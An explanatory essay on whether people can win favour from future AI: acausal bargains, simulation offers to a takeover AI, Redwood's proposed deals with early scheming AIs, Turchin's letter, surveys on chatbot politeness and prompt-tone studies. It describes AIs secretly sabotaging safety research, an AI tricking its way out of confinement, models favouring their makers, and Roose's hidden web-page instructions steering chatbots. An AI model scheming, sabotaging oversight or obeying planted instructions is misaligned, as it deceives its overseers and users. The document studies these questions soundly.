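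A critic objected that an agent following logical decision theory would reward you only if your help depended on whether it would do so. To make your help depend on that, you would have to examine the AI's code in far more depth than anyone can today. Leake answered that you don't need to be certain, and that some people are predictable enough. Yudkowsky, for example, could be relied on to reward those who helped him even if he didn't value reciprocity for its own sake. The critic thought that anyone who rewarded their helpers would do so because they did value reciprocity.

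The giver's motive hardly matters to someone hoping for a share of the reward. It matters more whether the giver is a person or an AI, because people can judge a person's character from years of conduct. A promise from someone with a long record of keeping their word is fairly credible, but a superintelligence that nobody has built has no such record.

### Cooperation that nobody repays

You can also gain by cooperating with people who never repay you. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from a game devised by the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter and must answer "C" or "D" without consulting the others. Answering "C" gives each of the other players $2, while answering "D" gives you $5. As in the prisoner's dilemma, "D" pays you more whatever the others do, but everyone gets $5 if all answer "D" and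 $38 if all answer "C".

Hofstadter called it superrationality to cooperate here for the same reason you would cooperate with a near-copy. Let *a* be the chance that any other player cooperates if you do, and *b* the chance if you don't. Cooperating earns you 38*a* dollars on average and defecting earns you 38*b* + 5, so cooperating is better if *a* exceeds *b* by more than about 13 percentage points.

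Oesterheld extended the idea to a universe, or a set of universes, so large that it contains many agents who think alike and can never meet. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and your world has little of it left. You can reduce it by one more unit, or do something worth 100 units to distant agents who value art, science and happy lives. Somewhere, an agent with those values faces the reverse choice in a world that has plenty of interesting things but also a lot of suffering. If you choose the 100 units, that is evidence that she will choose to reduce suffering in her world. Oesterheld argues that you should help even agents who can't help you, because your choice is also linked to the choices of others who can.

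This gives little comfort to someone who wants mercy from a particular AI. The benefits occur in places they will never see, and matter to them only if they care about what happens there. The link between their behavior and the AI's choice is also weak, because a superintelligence that has read the records already knows how they behaved and doesn't need to treat its own choice as evidence. Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications for dealings between agents on Earth, because there are fewer of them, they usually have better evidence about each other, and ordinary cooperation matters more.

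### Why an AI might owe us nothing

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, thinks people often mistake logical decision theory for a theory of friendliness. An agent that follows the theory takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, but it will take both if somebody fills the boxes without predicting its choice, and it will defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The agent has reason to cooperate only if the other side's behaviour depends on its choice, though the dependence can be slight. With the prizes in Newcomb's problem, taking one box is the better choice if the predictor is right just over 50.05% of the time.

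Soares's usual example is a paperclipper, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If people create one by accident, it has no bargain to honour. It turns people into paperclips because doing so gives it more paperclips.

Suppose that people have the paperclipper locked up and offer to release it in exchange for half the universe. (Soares expects it to trick or hack its way out long before this point.) They study it, guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word, and decide that a quarter of the universe on average is better than they would get from the next AI. Soares thinks these people will almost certainly die. They would also have released an AI that looked the same but planned to betray them, so the paperclipper gains nothing by being honest.

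If people release an honest AI with probability *a* and a traitor with probability *b*, handing over half the universe benefits the AI only when *a*/2 is greater than *b*, which means an honest AI must be more than twice as likely to be released as a traitor.

The less people ask of an AI in return, the less insight into it they need. A single star is such a tiny part of the reachable universe that an AI might spare one if people had even a minute ability to recognise an AI that would break its promise. Soares replies that a superintelligence could become confident enough that they had no such ability. It would need evidence equivalent to about 75 coin tosses, which it could get by studying human brains or by observing that people had looked in the wrong part of its code. He also thinks that if people did understand an AI well enough to verify such a promise, they could probably build one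 that treated them well without any bargain.

The same reasoning applies to the donor and the polite user. They can't tell whether the future AI will reward them, so they would have behaved the same way even if it weren't going to. A grateful AI could still reward them, but Soares thinks that building a kind AI is about as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### Ten planets for sparing one

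*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) argued that Soares had overlooked the best version of the bargain. If humanity solves alignment in some worlds and spreads across the universe, its descendants could run many simulations of societies on the verge of building advanced AI, realistic enough to fool a young AI that has just taken over. If the AI leaves the humans in peace and alters itself so that it can never harm them, the simulators reward it with ten real planets. If it attacks them, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a server to run on.

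A paperclipper in the real world can't rule out being in one of these simulations. By sparing the Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. On these figures, it should spare the Earth if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that it is in such a simulation.

Here people make the promise, and the AI behaves well in the hope that an unseen power will reward it. Matolcsi wanted the bargain to be an offer rather than a threat, so the simulators never torture anyone and try to ensure that even an AI that refuses is glad to have existed. The post lists how many planets an AI would receive for different behavior. An AI that kills people while taking over loses planets in proportion, and one that preserves only digital copies of people gets two. Matolcsi published the post mainly to give a future AI evidence that people would keep their promise,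 so it is partly addressed to that AI.

In the comments, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the deals proposal discussed below, advised against committing to the scheme, saying that acausal trade is potentially dangerous and that people could decide later. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could commit to it, comparing the promise to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books and action figures if they ever became rich. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep such a vow if it cost only one hundred-millionth of their fortune. Dai thought that people who valued every extra planet equally would still mind the loss.

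The bargain works like insurance, but the survivors will already know that they don't need it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains more generally that some deals benefit both sides only while both are uncertain how things will turn out, so the two sides have to make them early.

Lucius Bushnaq raised another objection, that an AI that had already won could also run simulations, and in them reward young AIs that ignored humans. If humanity's chances had been poor, AIs that won would control far more resources than human survivors did. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources compared with providing the reward. Some people would give up much more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally would not give up more than one to take it.

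Soares questioned whether the survivors would have enough resources to rescue the other worlds. Alignment may be equally hard in almost every branch of a many-worlds universe, in which case nearly all of our counterparts succeed or nearly all fail, even if we give humanity an even chance because we don't know how hard alignment is. If nearly all fail, the few survivors have too many dead worlds to rescue. They also don't know whether the AI in a lost world wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi thought it was enough that civilisations broadly like ours sometimes succeed, even if they diverged from ours two centuries ago.

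Matolcsi and Soares never agreed on how likely an AI should think it is that it lives in a simulation. In Matolcsi's example, half of all civilisations solve alignment, and each of these runs two simulations of an AI takeover. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should put the chance that it is in a simulation at two thirds. Soares replied that there are far too many possible AIs to simulate, so an AI should be almost certain that it is real. Matolcsi offered to let judges settle the matter for $100, and Soares agreed to put up the money.

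Both sides are guessing at quantities that nobody can measure. Matolcsi also listed several ways the plan could fail. For example, an AI in a hurry might kill billions of people while seizing power, or it might not take simulation arguments seriously. Even if the plan works, it offers no special benefit to appeasers, because an AI that accepted the bargain would spare rude people as well as polite ones.

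### Deals with AIs that already exist

People can make much firmer promises to an AI that is already running. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, concerns AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to have more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI might quietly sabotage safety research in the hope that a more powerful successor will take over and reward it. It would then itself be appeasing a future AI in advance. The paper compares it to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying the city in the hope that the conquering army will pay them.

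Redwood argues that people can usually make the AI a better offer, because they already exist and can agree on terms with it. The AI might reveal that it is misaligned, stop its sabotage and report security flaws. In return, people would donate money to a foundation that serves its interests. AIs aren't legal persons and can't enforce a contract, so trustees would represent them. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would then have a stake in a future that humans control, which would give it a reason to keep its word even while nobody can check.

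The AI's main problem is knowing whether to believe such offers. Developers choose what it learns and sees, and they routinely test it with invented situations, so an AI offered money for a confession could reasonably suspect an experiment. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden proposed that companies never deceive AIs about deals, and that they choose a special string of text and never lie to an AI when that string is present. He also proposed that they compensate AIs that are harmed as a result of helping people, especially if someone had deceived those AIs.

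The third remedy is retroactive reward with the roles reversed, with powerful investigators going back through old records to find out who deserves payment. But a company can announce the policy now and save what the investigators will need. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) describes how. The company would save the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of every model it deployed, unless the model asked it not to. It would log every use of its honesty tags, and a compliance officer would publish a report each quarter. Future models could read about this in their training data. They might still suspect that the evidence was faked, though a convincing fake would take considerable effort.

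The record of keeping promises to AIs is short and mixed so far. Finnveden criticised an experiment on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour, in which nobody honoured the offer made to the model even after it confessed. In a later experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Anthropic's Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment, and the main commitments to Claude were kept. Some of what the researchers had told Claude about its situation was false, but an Anthropic employee explained the truth when Claude asked for more information.

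Honesty wouldn't always be enough. Finnveden noted that if an AI gave up an 80% chance of taking over the world, no company could give it 80% of the future in return. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that a company has no authority to promise far-future resources on humanity's behalf. It recommends considering deals that people can complete soon and the AI can verify, such as immediate payment for evidence of misalignment that people can check at once.

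The same work warns that hopes of a distant reward could make an AI less responsive to its developers' offers. If an AI expects its developers to lose control, it may care more about how some later power will treat it than about what they are offering. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a related point about hungry dogs, which work less reliably for a trainer when spilled food is nearby. Expecting a kind future power could cause the same problem as expecting a cruel one, because an AI that thinks it will eventually get what it wants, whatever it does now, has less reason to accept a deal.

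## Public declarations of goodwill toward future AI

Some people publicly express goodwill toward a future AI in a letter, a creed or a joke that a machine may one day read. These declarations vary a good deal in their seriousness and their real audience.

| | How serious | Intended reader | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin's message | Entirely | A young and possibly hostile AI | Reasons to spare humanity |
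| The creed of Way of the Future, an AI church | Apparently serious | Possible members, and later the machines | A record of who helped |
| "I, for one, welcome our new overlords" | A joke | Other people | Surrender |
| Tom McGrath and roon's remarks about Claude | A joke, perhaps with some real concern behind it | People online, and perhaps later Claude models | Restraint in criticising Claude |

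### Reasoning with a hostile machine

Alexey Turchin's message contains very little flattery. Turchin entered the 2017 version for an AI alignment prize, and its central argument is that an AI could look after humanity using very few of its resources. If this took a millionth of the AI's resources but raised its own chance of survival by more than one in a million, the AI would benefit overall. People would also do very well, because a millionth of a galaxy's resources is the energy of about 100,000 stars.

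Turchin offers around 40 arguments to persuade the AI that its chances would improve. In several, he suggests that the AI may be in a simulation whose owners are testing how it treats its makers. There might be any number of further simulations above that one, so the AI could never be sure that the test was over. Another argument is that killing everyone is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can still kill them later if it finds a reason to.

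Having 40 arguments helps less than it seems to. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be about 3.9%. But many of them depend on an unseen observer, so those would probably fail together. The AI would also have to consider the opposing arguments. Turchin estimates that publishing the text improves humanity's chances of survival by on the order of 1%.

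The message also contains what Turchin calls "philosophical landmines", problems so hard that they might halt an AI forever. Turchin advises the AI not to read that section until it has adopted the earlier recommendations. An AI that read the whole message at once would learn that the person asking for its cooperation had also tried to disable it.

Turchin lists several predecessors. In 2007 Rolf Nelson promised that if people ever built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed humanity. This was an early version of Matolcsi's offer of ten planets, but with a threat instead of a reward. That same year J. Storrs Hall opened a book with a letter urging future AIs to keep the consciences people had given them, because a conscience would help them cooperate with each other. The closest thing on the list to a gift comes from the artist George Widener,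 who makes intricate pictures out of digits that he thinks only a future AI will be able to solve. He hopes the AI will then want to keep people around for entertainment.

Anyone can write to a future AI, including people who disagree with Turchin, so an AI that reads everything will find opposing appeals. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, a 2023 letter on Less Wrong, drew on Turchin's arguments. One commenter worried that such arguments might replace extinction with suffering, because they didn't clearly encourage an AI to maintain lives worth living. Someone else posted a counter-letter with the same title, which argued against preserving humanity and included tips for "casting off its shackles".

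A future superintelligence will also notice that humans have an obvious motive for arguing that humans should live. That motive weakens an argument less than it weakens praise, because the AI can check for itself whether extinction is irreversible but can't check in the same way whether praise is sincere.

### A church that planned to keep a list

In 2015, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and then Uber, filed papers for a church called Way of the Future. According to The MIT Press Reader, he told the US tax authorities that it would focus on the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence".

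The forum post *Way of the Future or artificial intelligence as a religion* preserves the text of the church's website, which declared that superintelligence was inevitable, that machines should have rights, and that control of the planet should pass peacefully from people to "people + 'machines'". The website asked for help rather than worship, and said everyone could and should contribute, even if they couldn't program or give money. Because all this might take a very long time, it asked readers to "please go back to work" in the meantime.

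The church's creed also said it might be important for the machines "to see who is friendly to their cause and who is not", so the church planned to record what each person had done to help, and for how long. It hoped that the future would treat humanity "like a beloved elder who created it". The creed contains no threats, but the record would also show, by omission, who hadn't helped.

Levandowski was blunter in a Wired interview quoted in Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all*. Comparing people's future position with that of animals today, he asked, "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" The question makes the church look a lot like advance appeasement, although its call for machine rights could also have come from real concern for machines.

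The church never had a building, and The Independent found no sign of regular meetings or rituals. Levandowski closed it and gave $175,172 to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The MIT Press Reader dates the closure to 2021 and a revival to 2023. It isn't clear whether anyone ever started the list.

### Welcoming our new overlords

The standard joke comes from a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons*. A newsreader, Kent Brockman, believes that giant ants have captured a space shuttle and are coming to conquer Earth. He announces that he, for one, welcomes "our new insect overlords", and offers to help round up others to work in their underground sugar caves. In 2011 the champion Ken Jennings, who was losing to IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, wrote under his final answer that he, for one, welcomed "our new computer overlords".

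The joke is about how fast Brockman changes sides, offering up his neighbours before anyone has asked him to surrender. People who repeat it about AI are usually talking to each other, and it lets them admit they are a little nervous without defending the worry.

In June 2026 the AI researcher Tom McGrath joked that criticising Claude was "bad from a basilisk point of view". The pseudonymous poster roon, known for working at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, replied with a comment about staying liked by Claude models. This differs from Brockman's joke because Claude already exists, and later versions may learn from what people post about it today. The exchange doesn't show that either of them has ever held back a criticism for this reason. If researchers did start to hold back, developers would hear less about their models' faults.

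### How a model learns about a person

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection, much of it from the web. If many pages link a name with a scandal, the model becomes more likely to mention the scandal when the name comes up. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* (2024) that text a model memorises is "memorialized in the language model". Public text is therefore the one way to reach future AIs that already works, at least in part.

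Kevin Roose, who wrote the article, had a personal interest in the question. In 2023 he had published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, and the story spread worldwide. In an extract carried by Longreads, he wrote that for months readers sent him screenshots of chatbots that seemed hostile when his name came up. One user asked a version of Llama 3, a Meta model released more than a year after Sydney, how it felt about Roose "these days". It produced several bitter paragraphs ending "I hate Kevin Roose." The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared Roose's situation to a real-life Roko's basilisk.

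Roose theorized that developers had trained other systems on the news stories, so those systems linked his name with the end of a well-known chatbot and "saw me as a threat". The training and the association are plausible, but the models would have seen him as a threat only if they had taken Sydney's side, and a simpler explanation is enough. Bjarnason argued in *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end* that chatbots produce statistically plausible text, which in this case just reflected what people online said about Roose. Neither writer could inspect the training data, and the Llama answer was one reply to a leading question.

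A German case supports the simpler explanation. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* mentions Martin Bernklau, a court reporter whom Microsoft's Copilot falsely accused of crimes he had spent years reporting on. His name had often appeared next to descriptions of crimes, but he hadn't done anything to offend a chatbot.

Roose tried to repair his reputation by adding flattering text about himself to his website, in white letters on a white background so that people wouldn't see it. He also added coded instructions telling AI models to describe him favourably. Within days, chatbots were praising him. As a test, he had included a claim that he won a Nobel Peace Prize "for building orphanages on the moon". ChatGPT repeated the claim but labelled it as humorous. Roose couldn't rule out that the praise was a coincidence, though the repeated moon claim shows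 that at least one chatbot had read the hidden text.

A few days is too short for companies to train new models, so the chatbots were probably finding the text through web search. Text found this way affects a chatbot's answers only while the page is online and the search finds it. Training on the text has a longer effect, but only until developers build another model from different data. Someone who wants to be on good terms with a superintelligence decades from now can't rely on either search or training.

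Models can also favour particular names. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models favour their own makers over other companies when answering questions about controversial news stories. A score of 0 means no difference, and 1 means a model is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to other companies. xAI scored 0.15. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035, sometimes naming a company in the question. Several gave higher probabilities when the company was their own maker, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when the company was Google. A public record of politeness would help only if a model favoured its admirers, and a model that favours its maker won't necessarily do that.

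### Writing for influence and writing for favour

Some writers now treat AIs as part of their audience. They may want influence, meaning that models pick up their ideas, or favour, meaning that models treat them well. One test is whether the writer would be satisfied if a model learned every idea but not who wrote it, since only favour depends on the model connecting the ideas to the writer.

In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, the economist Tyler Cowen wants both to influence AI models and to win their favour. He uses language models at least ten times as much as Google and expects other people to do the same, so persuading a model even slightly means reaching everyone who asks it a question. He also notes that scholars tend to cite people who cite them, and that models learn about reciprocity from human writing, so his advice on models is to "be nice to them and recognize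 their importance." Cowen admits that this is conjecture. He hopes only that models will pass on his ideas more often, and mentions no punishment for people who ignore them. Bloomberg's original headline in January 2025, *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, made the piece sound more like a plea for mercy.

In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern puts more weight on influence, arguing that people who stop publishing are erasing their values and preferences from future models. He would pay to have his website included in training data. He expects early text to matter most, because later systems may learn largely from AI-generated material.

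Gwern may also be the best example of someone with a good reputation among models. Today's models sometimes adopt a "Gwern" persona, a kind of mentor, when a conversation turns to what they are. Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, traces the persona to early essays on GPT-3 in which Gwern asked sympathetically what it was like to be such a system. Gwern contrasts this with what happened to Roose. The example is suggestive, but Gwern has written so much about AI that volume alone might explain the persona. Models that imitate a person also wouldn't necessarily treat that person kindly.

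Scott Alexander is much more doubtful. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, he imagines publishing a good argument for atheism. He thinks companies will probably train their models to stay neutral on religion regardless of the essay. If they don't, and an AI averages everything it has read, one essay would have almost no effect against millennia of religious writing, unless its author also posted thousands of novels on the same theme online. If the AI thinks the question through for itself, a superintelligence will soon get beyond anything the essay could teach it. Writing for AI would work only in some case between these, and Alexander can't see how such a case would arise.

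The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* frames the same uncertainty as a question of whether influence compounds with each new model or dilutes. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told the magazine that if it dilutes, what remains "feels like an overall rather uninspiring amount of influence."

Alexander's argument about averages is weaker when writers want to influence what a model produces about them. A million words are one ten-millionth of a collection of ten trillion, too few to change what a model produces about God, but they might be most of what exists about the writer. Writers can therefore shape their own reputations more easily than what a model produces about other subjects, unless, like Roose, they become famous for something that thousands of other people write about.

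Gwern thinks a superintelligence may one day be able to recreate people from what they wrote, and Cowen recommends telling AIs what upsets you and what you treasure so that future versions of you "come to life that much more". A kind AI could use such a record to reward you, but Roko's AI would need the same record to punish a convincing copy of you, so seeking favour in this way also carries a risk. The Less Wrong posters who tried to erase their traces had a different AI in mind from the writers who leave as many as possible. Alexander mostly finds the idea creepy, and doesn't want to be "an ape in some transhuman zoo".

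### What a declaration proves

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice from the speaker. Suppose that 100 people sincerely wish future AIs well, and another 900 only want an AI to think they do. If posting a friendly message requires no sacrifice, all 1,000 will post one. An AI that picks a message at random then has a 10% chance of finding a sincere author, the same chance it would have by picking one of the 1,000 people without reading any messages. Now suppose that posting is a costly signal, requiring enough sacrifice to deter nine in ten of the pretenders but none of the sincere. Of the 190 messages posted, 100 are sincere, so the chance rises to about 53%.

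Most declarations of goodwill require almost no sacrifice. Jokes commit the speaker to even less, because the joker can tell friends that it was only a joke and still hope that the AI takes it as a compliment. An AI clever enough to be worth appeasing would recognize this. In some cases it could read about the motive directly, since people who recommend being nice to AIs have published their reasons. Levandowski's remark about pets and livestock, for example, is in the same archives as his church's creed.

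These declarations are harder to interpret because other people also read them. Someone who praises an AI model in public may be trying to please an employer, amuse friends or attract readers, and an AI would have to rule out these motives before inferring how the author felt about it. Public disapproval can make a declaration more credible, though. The Christian Post's *False religion rising with robot messiah* accused Levandowski of idolatry and asked readers to pray for him. He faced a good deal of ridicule, which people who only repeat the joke about overlords never do. But some people are happy to put up with ridicule for the publicity it brings.

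The best reply to these objections is that a long, consistent record is harder to fake than a single message. Way of the Future seems to have recognized this when it planned to record how long each person had helped. Dated copies in web archives would expose most attempts to backdate friendly posts. Someone who had consistently defended the interests of machines for twenty years, and lost friends over it, would be much more convincing than someone who started only once a superintelligence had appeared.

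How convincing a long record of goodwill is depends on what a pretender hopes to gain. Suppose that keeping up the pretence costs $500 a year in time and embarrassment, and that a pretender sees a 1% chance of a reward worth $1 million. The expected reward is $10,000, so pretending is worthwhile for up to 20 years. If the reward is worth $1 billion, the expected reward is $10 million, far more than a lifetime of pretending would cost. The enormous stakes that make people want to appease a superintelligence therefore also make their records less trustworthy. Software makes the records less trustworthy still, because a program can now post friendly messages under somebody's name every day for decades at almost no cost.

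The most credible expressions of goodwill come from people who had no reason to expect a reward at the time. Gwern wrote sympathetically about GPT-3 in 2020, when few people thought a language model's opinion of them could matter. Goodwill is less credible from someone who starts expressing it now, after reading that it might be rewarded.

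## Politeness to chatbots, its motives and its effects

Most people who use chatbots say they are polite to them, and a minority say they do it in case machines take over. The best-known figures come from the publisher Future, which surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom in December 2024. Its website TechRadar reported that 67% of American AI users and 71% of British ones were polite. Of the polite users, 18% in the US and 17% in the UK gave a possible machine uprising as their reason.

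### How many people are polite out of fear

It helps to turn those percentages back into people:

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 510 | 518 |
| Used AI | 51%, about 260 | 45%, about 233 |
| Were polite to it | 67% of users, about 174 | 71% of users, about 166 |
| Were polite because of a possible uprising | 18% of polite users, about 31 | 17% of polite users, about 28 |

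In both countries this comes to about 12% of AI users. The figure is based on roughly 60 people, about 6% of everyone in the survey. Even if Future had picked its respondents at random, chance alone could have moved the 12% by about three points either way.

The way Future asked the question probably pushed the number up. The other reason offered was that saying "please" and "thank you" is nice, or the right thing to do. The shares for the two reasons add up to 100% in each country, so respondents apparently had to choose one. Those who say "please" to get better answers couldn't give that reason, and anyone who found the question silly could choose the obvious joke answer.

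Careless respondents also inflate the rarer answer when a question offers only two. If one polite user in ten clicked at random, half of those random clickers would choose the uprising, which would account for 5 of the 18 percentage points for that answer in the US.

Unreliable answers are a real problem in surveys whose respondents sign up for small rewards. In 2022 the Pew Research Center asked people in such a survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. Future's own results also showed the share of polite users in the UK rising by 11 points in three months, which is suspicious because people's manners rarely change that quickly.

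A Talker Research survey of 2,000 Americans in June 2024 found very different motives. Among polite users, 68% said "it's just my way" and 29% said that everyone deserves manners, human or not. If each person could give only one reason, at most about 3% of polite users, or about 1% of the whole sample, gave any other, including fear. Talker's respondents also earned points for taking part, and it didn't weight the results to match the population, so its figures aren't obviously better than Future's. But the gap between 3% and 18% shows how much the results depend on the answers offered. Probably between 1% and 12% of users are polite mainly out of fear.

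In the same survey, Talker found that a much larger share, 39% of Americans, thought our past behaviour toward AI, voice assistants and robots would one day be "taken into account somehow". This is not a measure of fear, though people could easily mistake it for one. Anyone who believes this has a possible motive for appeasement, but may still be polite for ordinary reasons, or not be polite at all. The wording is also vague enough to cover a company that keeps records of abusive customers.

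Other beliefs that could support appeasement are about as common. In January 2025, 40% of American users of language models thought it likely that the models would develop their own identity and goals within a decade, according to Imagining the Digital Future's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025). Only 239 people answered that question, so the margin of error was 7.5 points. Still, far more people seem to expect AIs to have their own goals than are polite to chatbots for that reason.

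Surveys that leave out motives give fairly similar estimates of how many people are polite to chatbots. In July 2025, 67% of British adults who used chatbots or similar tools said they always or sometimes used polite language, and 14% said they never did, according to Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025). Moore's *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (2026) provides the newest British figure and reports that some people even apologise. Americans are more divided about whether people should be polite to chatbots. No answer reached a majority among the 3,516 Americans who responded to YouGov's *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots* (2025).

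Many people are both polite and rude to chatbots. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* describes a survey by the software company Tidio, in which most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once and many were rude and polite in the same conversation. In Talker's survey, only 7% said they were sometimes impolite to AI. But the company Searchable analysed millions of messages that Americans sent to chatbots between September 2025 and September 2026, and found that about a third of users had sworn at or insulted one.

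Chatbot use has also grown, from a third of US adults in 2024 to about half by February 2026, according to the Pew Research Center. Newer users may be either more or less nervous than the early users whom Future and Talker questioned.

None of these surveys asked whether polite users would stop if they knew that no future AI would ever find out.

### Other reasons to say "please"

People were polite to computers long before they could have conversations with them. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University asked people to work with a computer and then rate its performance. Those who typed their ratings into the same computer gave higher ratings than those who used a different computer or pencil and paper. They behaved as if they were sparing the computer's feelings, but denied that they would ever do this. Nass described this with the phrase "computers are social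 actors", meaning that people apply social rules to a machine that gives them the right cues, such as using language and taking turns, without believing that it is a person.

The computers in those experiments could only display text, and nobody feared retaliation from them. Satnavs are a more recent example. In a poll of 1,500 UK adults by the greeting-card company Moonpig, 23% said they thanked AI tools such as ChatGPT, and 27% said they thanked their car's navigation system (IT Brief UK, *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues*, 2026). Moonpig has a commercial interest in gratitude, but no obvious reason to favour satnavs over chatbots. Habit must explain much of this politeness, since hardly anyone can be afraid of what a satnav might one day do to them.

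Some people are polite to chatbots because they expect a better answer. In the Ipsos survey, 36% thought that polite language made a helpful answer more likely, and 49% thought it made no difference. This motive has nothing to do with a future AI, because the user expects the benefit within seconds.

Parents and teachers have another reason for encouraging politeness, which is to protect children's manners. Scientific American reported complaints from some parents that children who barked orders at voice assistants were becoming less respectful. In 2018 Google introduced "Pretty Please", a feature to encourage children to ask nicely, and Amazon introduced a similar one called "Magic Word".

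Ross, who trains teachers to use AI, stopped saying "please" and "thank you" to chatbots to save time, computation and electricity, but still says them in front of students, who are the intended audience. Ross also sees a risk that children will conclude that chatbots are people if schools punish rudeness to a chatbot the way they punish rudeness to classmates.

Autumn Edwards, who studies communication between people and machines at Western Michigan University, told Scientific American that companies sometimes hire people to pose as chatbots because customers expect less from a machine. Some of these workers have described horrific psychological effects from what customers said to them. This is a reason to be polite to chatbots even if no AI could ever feel or remember anything.

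Concern for the AI itself is harder to measure. Talker found that 48% of Americans thought AI deserved politeness, but in the Ipsos survey only 13% agreed that AI can feel emotion, and 64% disagreed. About 1,211 of the 2,189 people in the Ipsos sample were polite to AI, and about 1,401 disagreed that it can feel emotion. Those groups add up to 423 more than the whole sample, so at least 423 people were in both. At least a third of the polite users therefore disagreed that AI can feel emotion, which limits how much of Britain's politeness could come from concern for its feelings.

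The heads of AI companies have helped keep the precautionary motive in public discussion. In April 2025 a user of X wondered how much OpenAI had lost in electricity costs because people say "please" and "thank you" to its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "tens of millions of dollars well spent--you never know". Elon Musk has said that torturing a superintelligence is probably unwise because "It might want to get revenge," a remark Ross quotes.

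Altman was joking, and the amount was an offhand guess. But as his reply suggests, courtesy is an odd way to win an AI's favour, because the company pays for most of it. If the bill was $50 million for 500 million users, each person's politeness cost OpenAI about ten cents. An AI looking for proof that users would sacrifice something to show goodwill wouldn't find it here. Ordinary politeness is still reasonable, since it takes almost no effort and is probably a little more likely to please a future AI than to annoy it.

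The British government has advised people that there is no point in saying "thank you" to a chatbot, according to Telepolis.pl's *Rząd doradza*.

### Does tone change the answer?

Appeasement makes sense only if an AI responds to how people treat it. Researchers can at least test whether today's models do. They usually ask a model the same questions politely and rudely, then score its answers.

The first well-known test came from Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?* They wrote eight versions of each prompt, from very courteous to openly insulting, in English, Chinese and Japanese. For one of the tasks, the models answered multiple-choice exam questions. The English results for the two extremes were:

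| Model | Correct with the most polite prompt | Correct with the rudest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4 | 75.8% | 76.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.1% | 28.4% |

After an insult, Llama 2 scored barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. It may have responded to the abuse instead of the question. GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, scored about the same whether the prompt was polite or insulting. Scientific American reported that the researchers recommended moderate politeness, because excessive flattery could also make the answers worse. These models are now very old, and the results matter mainly because people still cite them as proof that politeness improves answers.

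Dobariya and Kumar (2025) got the opposite result in *Mind Your Tone*. They took 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, wrote each in five tones, and ran the 250 prompts through GPT-4o ten times. Its accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones.

The difference of four percentage points in this experiment amounts to two questions on a 50-question test, which is weak support for headlines suggesting that people should insult their chatbots. Asking the same questions ten times shows that GPT-4o handled them consistently, but not that the pattern would hold for a different 50. The rude and polite prompts also differed in more than attitude, since courtesy adds words unrelated to the problem.

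Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, ran a more demanding test in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, the first of their Prompting Science reports. They gave GPT-4o and a smaller version of it 198 very difficult science questions, asking each question 100 times with each wording. Some prompts began with "Please" and others with "I order you". The wording could change the success rate on individual questions by as much as 60 percentage points, but politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the differences almost disappeared over the whole set.

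This probably explains why so many people have firm opinions about tone. A user who adds "please" and sees a wrong answer become right has seen a real change, but can't know whether the same will happen with the next question.

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in May 2025 that models tend to do better if people threaten them with physical violence. In a later report in the series, the Wharton researchers tested several threats, including a kick and a punch, and offers of tips of up to a trillion dollars. Neither approach made a significant difference to the models' overall accuracy, though accuracy on individual questions again rose or fell substantially. The models had no reason to believe the threats or the offers, so the result is little evidence of how an AI would treat a serious offer.

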